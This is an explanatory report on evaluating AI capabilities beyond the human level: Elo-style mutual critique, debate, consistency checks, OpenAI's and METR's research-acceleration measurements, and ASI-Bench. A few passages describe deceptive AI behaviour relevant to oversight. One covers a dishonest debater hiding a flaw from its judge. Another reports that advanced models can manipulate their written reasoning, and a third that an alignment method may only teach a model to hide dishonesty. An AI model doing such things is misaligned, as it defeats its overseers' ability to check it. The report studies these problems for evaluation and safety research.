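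Prediction loss misses much of the difference in capability between OpenAI's models. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and the later model was far more capable. Lorica also reports Anthropic's point that if companies agreed to limit loss, they would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

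Prediction loss is also hard to compare between models trained on different data, because a model that has read more code will usually predict code better, even if it is no better at anything else. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, decided not to use loss on a fixed text for such comparisons. They trained small models with the methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025 and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, while better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They needed human-written tasks to measure the gain from data, which was the larger of the two.

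An average over all tokens can also hide a large improvement on the few tokens that matter most. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token proof expresses the decisive idea. If a new model raises the probability of that token from 1% to 90% and predicts all the others exactly as before, its average loss on the proof falls by only 0.0045, about a fifth of OpenAI's yearly improvement before 2026. Yet the new model would find the idea 90 times as often.

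## Comparing models without an answer key: mutual critique and consistency checks

Unlike pretraining loss, chess ratings need no answer key at all, and they have placed computer programs above every human player for years. The Elo system, the standard method in chess, predicts a player's average score against an opponent rated D points lower:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

The highest chess rating any person has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. In September 2008, a Swedish association that tests chess programs rated the best one at 3238, on a scale it had calibrated in 2000 with games between programs and people. If the two scales still agreed, that program would have scored about 89% against Carlsen at his peak, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as half.

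Nobody had to judge whether the program's moves were good, because a beginner can recognise checkmate at the end of a game that no grandmaster understands. The difficulty comes from the opponent, so the test also gets harder as the players improve, without anyone having to write harder tasks. A program doesn't have to play people if it beats other programs that have played them.

But Elo ratings are only relative. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so only games against people tie the programs' scale to the human one. And if a program wins every game, the results set no upper limit on its rating, just as a perfect benchmark score sets no upper limit on a system's ability. Testers therefore need opponents that can sometimes beat or draw with it.

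In mathematics, no rule decides which model wins when two models give different answers. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns such disputes into a game.

### The post-comprehension regime

Marro and colleagues use the term "post-comprehension regime" for a situation in which ordinary benchmarks can no longer measure significant improvements in leading language models. At least one of four conditions then holds:

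- People cannot reliably write questions that are hard enough.
- People cannot confirm a reference answer, even if a model proposes one.
- People cannot judge a response as a whole.
- People cannot tell a difficult question from an ambiguous or faulty one.

If all these conditions held, most of the human work that benchmarks have relied on would end. Proof checkers help only when someone can state the problem correctly in a formal language, so Marro and colleagues wanted a method that also works for ordinary written arguments.

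Their method relies on the fact that checking one alleged error can be much easier than checking a whole answer. Perhaps nobody can verify an entire 50-page proof, but a mathematician can often decide whether one step follows from the previous one. Likewise, a single counterexample, failed test or contradiction between two lines can prove an answer wrong.

This idea has a theoretical basis in research on debate, a method in which two AI models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much the judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a single step it considers wrong. The judge reads the location of that step, its result and its two inputs. For a computation of s simple logical steps, this takes log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million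 steps. Doubling the length of the computation adds one bit. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) contains a related result for disputes that depend on human judgement, in which the number of judgements stays fixed however long the computation is.

These results help only if the honest debater can find the error. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes a known weakness, the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a dishonest debater makes an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. Suppose a proof relies on the false claim that a certain 600-digit number has no prime factor ending in 7. Anyone could confirm a counterexample with one division, but perhaps no critic could find one.

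### One question's path through the protocol

In Marro and colleagues' Critique-Resilient Benchmarking protocol, AI models write questions, answer them and criticise each other's answers. The protocol uses three kinds of critique.

| Critique | Alleged fault | Result if the judges uphold it |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The answer contains a specific error | The model that answered loses |
| Obscurity | The answer lacks something that people need in order to check it | The model that answered loses |
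| Ill-posedness | The question is ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory | The question is void |

Suppose model A generates the problem of finding the smallest whole number n, counting from zero, for which n² + n + 41 is not prime. A must also supply its own answer, which is 40, because 40² + 40 + 41 = 1,681 = 41 × 41. It also lists the results for the 40 smaller values of n, which are all prime.

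First, every other model looks for faults in the question and in A's answer, and a single upheld critique of any kind removes the question. If A had allowed negative numbers, for example, another model could have pointed out that infinitely many of them give a result that isn't prime, so there is no smallest one.

The question passes, and model B answers 41, because 41 divides all three terms of 41² + 41 + 41. A must accept this answer or criticise it. A objects that B overlooked 40 and gives the factors of 1,681. The two models can debate the objection for up to five turns each, and then the other models vote on it. A unanimous vote is final. Otherwise a person decides, and in this case needs to do only one multiplication, without testing the 40 smaller numbers or working out the right answer.

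Because the judges rule only on the alleged error, B can win with a wrong answer. If A had criticised a correct step, the judges would have had to reject the critique, even if they had noticed the real mistake. B can also lose with a correct answer, because if B had answered 40 without showing that the smaller values give primes, A might have won with an obscurity critique. A system that reached correct results by reasoning nobody could follow would therefore get the same marks as one that was wrong.

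### From disputes to ratings

The probability that B's answer survives comes from the logistic model described at the beginning of the report:

P = σ(β − α − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Here β is B's strength at answering, α is the general difficulty of A's questions for other models, and δ is how much harder this question is than A's others. If β is 2, α is 1 and δ is 0.5, B has a 62% chance of success. Nobody labels the questions as easy or hard. If B fails, the fitted values shift to make that failure more likely. Other models' results on the same question help show whether B was weak or the question was hard.

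α also depends on how well A finds errors. When B's answer survives, the question may have been easy or A may have missed a mistake, and the result is the same either way. Marro and colleagues therefore don't treat α as a measure of general ability. They set the average β to zero because, as in chess, only differences between ratings affect the predictions. If every model improved at answering by the same amount, their β values would not change.

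### The experiment with eight models

Each of eight models wrote one question in each of 44 fields of mathematics, with up to five attempts to produce a valid one. Of the 352 questions, 271 passed the gate. The table also gives each model's share of correct answers, as judged by the stronger model GPT-5.4, and its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students.

| Model | Questions past the gate (of 44) | Correct answers | AIME 2025 |
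|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 44 | 98.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 97.4% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44 | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44 | 96.7% | 89.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 | 44.5% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 39.1% | 7.5% |
| Phi-4 | 15 | 31.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8 | 15.7% | 5.8% |

The seven other models attempted each valid question, which gave 1,897 results. The model that wrote the question accepted the answer in 1,201 cases and disputed it in 618, and in the other 78 the answering model gave no answer. The AI judges settled most of the disputes and passed 44 to people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science. In the end, the answering model won 1,226 times and the model that wrote the question won 671 times. Including trial runs and disputes about the questions themselves, people ruled on 186 claims in about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour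 per claim.

The ratings were stable. When Marro and colleagues fitted the rating model to four-fifths of the data, it correctly predicted 92% of the remaining results, compared with 65% for always predicting the more common result. The answering models' ratings also had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with their scores on three mathematics competitions.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the eight models fall into two groups of four that are very far apart. A test that separated the groups but ordered the models within each group at random would still average a rank correlation of 0.76. The experiment shows that the method can tell GPT-5.2 from GPT-4o, but hardly tests whether it can rank the four leading models.

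Marro and colleagues also replaced the human judges with each of the eight models in turn, to simulate a future in which people judge systems stronger than themselves. Even with GPT-3.5 as the judge, the order of the models stayed the same, and no replacement lowered the rank correlation below about 0.98. However, people had decided only 44 of the 1,897 results, so even poor judges could have changed the ranking only slightly.

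In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4 agreed with 95% of GPT-3.5's critiques, although GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly. This agreement doesn't show that GPT-3.5 can tell right answers from wrong ones. Marro and colleagues also report each critic's F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases. The scores are almost exactly what they would be if nearly all the agreed verdicts had been of one kind, either "correct" or "incorrect", so a critic that always gave that verdict would have done about as well.

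The experiment also did not reach the post-comprehension regime. The published sample questions resemble exercises for advanced mathematics students, such as finding the singular points of a curve, so experts could have checked the answers in full.

### What a surviving answer proves

An answer survives if the available critics fail to refute it. To look for wrong answers among those that survived, Marro and colleagues compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same questions. GPT-5.4 judged 160 pairs (4.2%) to be incompatible, so at least one answer in each pair had to be wrong. The rate was 15% to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% among the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers survive as models improve. But two models that make the same mistake give compatible answers, so this comparison cannot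 detect shared errors.

Different models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that four models all got the same 6 of 46 GPQA questions wrong, although faults in the questions might explain some of these cases.

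Shared errors also weaken a panel of judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. At that correlation, nine judges provide as much information as about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole test if their errors were independent. At the same correlation, the six judges who voted on each of Marro and colleagues' disputes would provide as much information as about two independent ones.

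People never see a wrong verdict if the AI judges are unanimous, or a wrong answer if the question's author accepts it. Having people check a random sample of unanimous verdicts and accepted answers would reveal some of the shared errors, but only those that people can recognise. *League of LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme in which models write questions and grade each other without human judges. The paper cites the stability of the rankings as evidence for the scheme, but models that share misconceptions would also produce stable rankings.

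The gate could also reject a correctly answered problem because only one model in the pool can solve it. The weaker models might mistake a correct step for an error, or uphold an obscurity critique because none of them can follow the argument. The gate would then act as a solvability filter, with AI models as the reviewers. The four strongest models got a question past the gate in every field, so there is no sign that this happened often. But none of the four was far ahead of the others, and each had five attempts per field, so a model could have replaced a hard question that the critics rejected with an easier one.

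If the question passes and all the other models fail it, its author's α rises. The author's β, its rating as an answerer, does not, because it depends only on how the author answers other models' questions. A model far ahead of the rest would answer all of those correctly, so its β would depend heavily on a statistical assumption that pulls extreme ratings towards the average. Like the unbeaten chess program, it could be measured accurately only against rivals close to its strength.

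### Contradictions as proof of error

An older method needs neither a rival model nor a critic. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for answers that cannot all be right. For example, if a model gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong. Evaluators can detect the error before the tournament, without knowing which forecast is wrong.

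Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board does not affect the game, so the rating should not change. It changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. The ratings before and after a player's only legal move should also match, but they differed by more than 0.25 in 0.05% of 400,000 positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move for Black that lowered its own estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to zero.

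These mistakes are too rare to keep Leela from beating people, so they don't show up in its rating. When Leela searched eight times as much per position, it made between a third and a sixth as many mistakes, but didn't eliminate them. Looking specifically for bad cases uncovered up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling did.

Fluri and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for forecasts. They converted each inconsistency to a scale from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

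| What should hold | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A running total never falls, and a record never gets worse | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the first three checks but only slightly better on the fourth, which is the most complex. Chance variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the first rule fell to 2.9%, but those of the rewording rule rose to 17.3%. So training a model to pass one check may not make it more consistent in general.

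Simple checks can also become too easy. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did very well on checks of two basic rules of probability. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found inconsistencies when GPT-5.1 used a news search to forecast related events separately.

### Consistency without ability

Consistency checks can prove that a model has made an error, but not that any of its answers is right. A chess program that rated every position 0 would pass all of Fluri and colleagues' chess checks, even though it couldn't tell a winning position from a losing one. A forecaster that always answered 50% would pass the first two forecasting checks in the table.

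Consistency might still be a useful sign of ability among systems that are really trying to answer. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by the profit someone could make from it. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a gambler can sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

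More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. The correlation between overall inconsistency and forecasting error ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. For individual checks, the correlation reached 0.92 on one check of conditional probabilities but was −0.36 on another check, where more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on events up to 2028, so researchers can compare forecasters years before the outcomes are known.

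The link between consistency and accuracy weakens when someone deliberately makes forecasts consistent. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the gambler's profit. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. Yuan and colleagues used an AI model without task-specific training to reconcile GPT-5.1's forecasts, which removed all the measured inconsistency but increased the forecasting error by 4%. A model they trained to weigh the reasoning behind the forecasts removed only 82% to 90% of the inconsistency but reduced the error by 9.3%.

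Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, extend the method to errors that two models share. They give both models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In an invented example with 100 pairs, both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. These six contradictions prove shared errors without an answer key. In the other four pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks the same as both models being right.

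In tests of 15 models on three sets of claims, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, while contradictions could prove an error in only 2% to 11%. Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but hardly reduced the number they shared. Gorbett and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no amount of unlabelled data can rule out the remaining errors. If the truth of the two claims in a pair were reversed, the models' correct agreement would become a shared error, but their recorded answers would be the same.

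## Detecting research ability above the human level

AI companies particularly want to know whether a system can do AI research better than people. Such a system could help design a better successor, which could then do the same. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that some people hope this process will produce better ways to control AI systems, while many safety experts fear that the systems' abilities would grow faster than our ability to control them. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but admits that it doesn't yet know how to complete the process safely.

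### Why safety decisions need an upper bound

A success such as proving the Riemann hypothesis would show only the minimum a system can do. A company that wants to show that a model cannot yet take over its research needs to establish the maximum, and the dangerous mistake is to overlook an ability the model has.

Anthropic's assessments in 2026 show how hard it has become to set this maximum. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if 16 randomly chosen researchers all say no, as many as 17% of their colleagues could disagree (the 95% confidence limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/16)).

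METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any key field. The absence of such reports is evidence about a widely used model, but it isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release the model.

Benzinga (2026) reports that by August Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research less than twofold, but with less confidence than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the company's report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. These estimates were too uncertain to show whether the true figure was above or below two. METR's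 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In early 2026, a METR member argued that benchmarks able to set upper bounds on AI abilities were running out, and described problems with possible replacements. Experiments on how much AI helps people take months, outsiders may distrust a company's survey of its own staff, and the public would have to trust any auditor who sees confidential data. More fundamentally, the member argued, if AI systems do become dangerous, no accurate method will produce a reassuring upper bound.

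Some readers of that argument thought there was still plenty to measure. One suggested giving models unsolved problems, and another trying them on real work that needs doing anyway. A third objected that proving theorems is like chess, in that a system could be better at it than people and still be unable to do much of what people do. Unsolved problems can't supply the missing upper bound, but real work is more promising. The third reader's objection is a reason to look at the parts of research that benchmarks leave out.

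### Unsolved work and unrecognisable work

A task can be beyond people because it is unsolved, meaning that nobody has done it yet but people could tell if someone succeeded. It can also be unrecognisable, in which case people can't tell a good result from a bad one even when they see it. A solvability filter removes unsolved tasks from a benchmark, but unrecognisable tasks rarely reach the filter because nobody can write a scoring rule for them.

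| Work | How people can tell that it succeeded | When they can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program | They time it and compare its output with the original's | Within minutes or hours |
| Proving a known conjecture | A proof checker accepts the proof | Within days |
| Choosing a research direction | They compare the results with what other directions would have produced | Months or years later, if ever |
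| Designing a test of AI systems | They see whether its results predict how the systems behave in use | After the systems are in use |
| Judging whether an alignment method works | They see whether the system behaves well when it could do harm unnoticed | Perhaps only after the harm |

A choice of research direction is hard to grade because the alternative is usually never tried. If a laboratory has enough computers for only one of two six-month projects, it sees only that project's results. A good result doesn't show that the other project would have done worse. Evaluators could ask an AI system to predict the results of experiments that the laboratory will run anyway, then score the predictions. This would test an important part of research judgement, but not whether the experiments were worth running.

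Alignment methods, which aim to make an AI system act as its developers intend, are also hard to judge because the system being tested may affect the evidence. A method that makes a model honest can produce the same test results as one that only teaches it to hide its dishonesty. Developers have tried to tell the two apart by reading the model's written reasoning, but Kahn reports a warning from OpenAI's Pachocki that this check is becoming less reliable. Advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning, and they can complete some complex tasks without writing any down. More capable models may therefore make good alignment work harder to recognise as well as harder to do.

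People can also find ways to check some work that they couldn't judge before. No mathematician could have judged 17 million lines of proof by reading them, but Lean could check them. There is no equivalent tool for checking research directions or alignment methods.

### OpenAI's record of delegated tasks

OpenAI has measured AI agents on the real work that its researchers give them (*Research acceleration*, September 2026). An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Nobody had to invent tasks or confirm in advance that they were solvable, because the researchers asked for what they needed.

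OpenAI updated the figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The table shows how often agents succeeded without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The September charts left out sessions whose outcome the classifier was uncertain about. If u is the share of uncertain sessions and r is the success rate among the rest, the success rate across all sessions lies between r(1 − u) and r(1 − u) + u. If a fifth of the sessions were uncertain, a reported 46% would mean a true rate between 37% and 57%, and a reported 23% a true rate between 18% and 38%. These ranges hardly overlap, so the success rate must have risen unless nearly all the uncertain sessions in March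 were successes and nearly all those in October were failures.

OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, and EconoTimes doesn't report how the new method treats uncertain outcomes. If OpenAI again left them out, the 46% covers only the tasks with a clear result, and the rate across all tasks could be higher or lower.

Leaving out uncertain sessions matters more when the question is whether agents have abilities that people lack. A repaired program or a crashed training run has a clear outcome, but a proposal for a new line of research usually doesn't, so the charts probably leave out much of the work that is hardest to recognise. This works like a solvability filter, except that it comes after the work and removes results that the classifier can't judge. An idea whose value becomes clear only a year later would count as uncertain or even as a failure.

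The results also depend on what researchers choose to delegate. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. If a team delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from a quarter of its requests to three quarters, the overall success rate would rise from 39% to 66% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers may also give harder tasks to agents they have come to trust, which would hide some of the improvement. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI warned that changes in delegation could have affected the comparison.

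The agents' failures on these tasks are better evidence of their limits than failures on open problems, because OpenAI's researchers presumably expected most of the tasks to be possible. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs this much help can't fully replace a researcher. But good researchers also fail at some research tasks, so a fair comparison would require knowing what share of the tasks people complete in the estimated time.

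We can learn little from these figures about the choice of research directions. OpenAI says that people still set its priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text agents produce. The amount of text is a poor measure of importance, since a decision that determines a year's work may take one paragraph. But if researchers rarely ask agents to make such decisions, we can't tell from the record whether agents would make them well.

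### METR's tests of judgement

METR added tests of judgement to its evaluations of public models in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues state in their report's title that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. In one test, according to Newsroom America, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

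The simplest explanation for the first result is that the designs were bad. A good evaluation usually has some merits a specialist can see, such as a clear task and a scoring rule that is hard to cheat. Even if the raters had missed the cleverest designs, they should have found some competent ones useful. The result is therefore good evidence that the models could not reliably do this work at the level METR needs.

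If raters reject every evaluation the models designed, that is only limited evidence about how often the models produced something exceptional. Raters might reject an evaluation better than their own because it measures an ability they had never thought of and consider irrelevant, or because they can't predict what its results would mean. The chance that they reject every design also depends on how many there are and how strict the raters are. If they considered only one in ten human designs useful, they would reject all ten AI designs of the same quality 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

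METR could test the raters by mixing AI-written designs with those of its own researchers and hiding who wrote which. It could also run the designs instead of only reading them. For example, one team could train several models with hidden faults, and another could see which evaluations exposed them. People could then recognise a better evaluation from its results, even if they did not understand in advance why it would work. But this would cover only faults that the first team knew how to create.

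If the test on philosophical arguments is scored against other people's opinions, a system with better judgement than those people can lose marks for being right. Suppose experts' average scores correlate at 0.8 with the true quality of the arguments. A perfect judge's scores would then correlate at only 0.8 with the experts' scores. Another person who shares the experts' tastes and blind spots might reach 0.85 and appear to be the better judge.

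This possibility doesn't make it likely that current models have exceptional research ability that experts fail to recognize. If they did, they should at least do well on arguments with a flaw that experts can confirm once someone points it out. A test restricted to such arguments would resemble mutual critique, but it would leave out arguments whose quality remains in dispute, where better judgement would be most valuable.

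METR saw clear progress in Claude Mythos 5.2 but was uncertain about the limit of its abilities. In observations from September, METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR drafted the summary of its views, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text.

### ASI-Bench: research projects with less and less guidance

*ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 research projects that a program can score. The projects come from 11 fields, including astronomy, medicine and robotics. An agent receives data and a goal, and must choose a method, carry it out and deliver results in a required form.

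Each project has four versions, with the same data and scoring rules but different amounts of guidance. In one project, the agent must predict how a two-dimensional system changes over time. The version with full guidance supplies the equation and a procedure for solving it. The next describes only the type of equation and suitable methods. In the third, the agent gets only the goal, the observations and the required outputs, so it has to work out the equation itself. The fourth adds irrelevant information to the third.

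| What the agent receives | Average score of 18 systems | GPT-5.6 Sol, highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.9 | 71.8 |
| Method only | 29.1 | 49.6 |
| Goal and data only | 26.6 | 51.6 |
| Goal, data and distractions | 27.0 | 50.4 |

Removing the detailed procedure lowered the average score by 22 points, but removing the method as well lowered it by only another 2.5. Zhou and colleagues infer that agents find it harder to turn a method into a working procedure than to choose the method. Another explanation is that the methods were easy to guess. The projects came from existing scientific sources, so a strong system could recognise a familiar type of problem and use the usual method. Choosing the usual method takes much less originality than finding one that no scientist has thought of.

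The benchmark can't settle whether an AI can do research beyond the human level because of how its projects were selected. More than 40 experts started with over 1,300 ideas and kept 60 projects, or fewer than 5%. They spent more than 31,000 hours on this work, about 517 for each project they kept. Every project needed a reference solution that ran from start to finish, so the benchmark includes only projects that somebody could already do. Reviewers also revised or removed projects with "unintended solution paths". This prevents cheating, but an unexpected path can also be a discovery, and reviewers have to be able to tell the difference.

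The same process makes failures informative, because the reference solution shows that each project is possible. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.6 when given only the goal and data, which is good evidence that it could not reliably do such projects under the test conditions. At a lower effort setting, the same model scored only 40.9, so the limit depends partly on how much reasoning the testers allowed. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since then. A future system that scored close to the maximum would show that it can do known kinds of research without instructions.

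### How fast Anthropic's research is moving

Evaluators can look at whether a company that uses AI systems is making faster progress, instead of giving the systems research tasks. METR did this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, interviewed around 15 staff and examined internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

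METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The article omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks, which matters because progress on research judgement may have been much slower.

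The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR considered whether the difference arose because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

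METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If this means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would have progressed 1.2 times as fast as before without the additional help from AI, instead of 2 times as fast, so AI would have multiplied the pace by about 1.7. METR considered this guess very uncertain and thought that other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

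Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms which important evidence was missing. But METR reported that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so careful readers might have reached different conclusions from the full evidence. The public has to rely on METR's reading.

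### Outcomes compared with task scores

An outcome measure doesn't require anyone to predict which tasks a research system should be able to do, so it could detect some work that people wouldn't otherwise recognise. If an AI system found a method that no researcher understood, and the method produced better models, the improvement would still show up in the results. But somebody has to measure whether the new models are better. METR's main measure was an index of benchmarks, and people validated many of their tasks, so the solvability filter still applies to the final measurement.

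The estimate also depends on the kind of task. When Epoch AI analyzed whether AI capabilities have accelerated, it found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. It warned that progress may not have accelerated as much elsewhere. An index made up largely of easily checked tasks could start rising twice as fast while the ability to choose good research questions hardly changed.

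A ratio between two speeds also depends on the units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing scale of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. Suppose an index rises by 10 points in one year and 20 in the next. The rate of progress has doubled if every point represents the same improvement, but it hasn't changed if the later points each represent half as much. METR's analyses show how much the estimate depends on some of its choices, but they cannot establish how much improvement each point represents.

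Progress can also accelerate without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that growth in its index had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time companies began to develop reasoning models. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown substantially. If experiments per person and computing power had both doubled, the number of experiments alone would not show that agents had made anyone more productive.

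Measures closer to daily work tend to give larger figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a fourfold gain that Anthropic had reported, and considers it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do four hours' work in one, across all activities. A gain that large would have an enormous effect on the company.

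Even if people really worked four times as fast, research would speed up by less than that. By Amdahl's law, if half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to finish, speeding up the other half fourfold makes the whole project only 1.6 times as fast. Because a large gain in ability can have a modest effect on outcomes, an outcome measure may set an upper bound on the speed of research without setting one on the AI system's ability. The same system could have a much larger effect if the laboratory later gets more computers.

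Faster research also doesn't prove that AI systems are better researchers than people. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Many agents that were each worse than a researcher could still speed up a laboratory by doing its routine jobs. A company could test research judgement by giving two groups the same models, agents and computing power, and having people choose the experiments in one group and an AI system in the other. If the AI system's group repeatedly produced better models, people could tell that the system chose better experiments without understanding why it chose them.

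Such experiments are difficult to run even for ordinary programming. In early 2025, METR found that developers took 19% longer with AI tools. When it repeated the experiment, it cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it believes affected who took part. It also couldn't reliably measure how long developers worked when they used several agents at once. METR (2026) concluded that AI was probably helping developers more than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more.

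Outcome measures are also slow. METR published its assessment of Anthropic 85 days after starting work there. In that time, a company progressing at twice its former pace would have made 170 days of progress at the old pace. A task score can be available before a company releases a model or uses it widely for research, but an effect on the pace of research appears only after people have used the model. If an upper bound is meant to help decide whether that use is safe, a company can use outcomes to correct a mistaken decision, but it still needs tests before making one.
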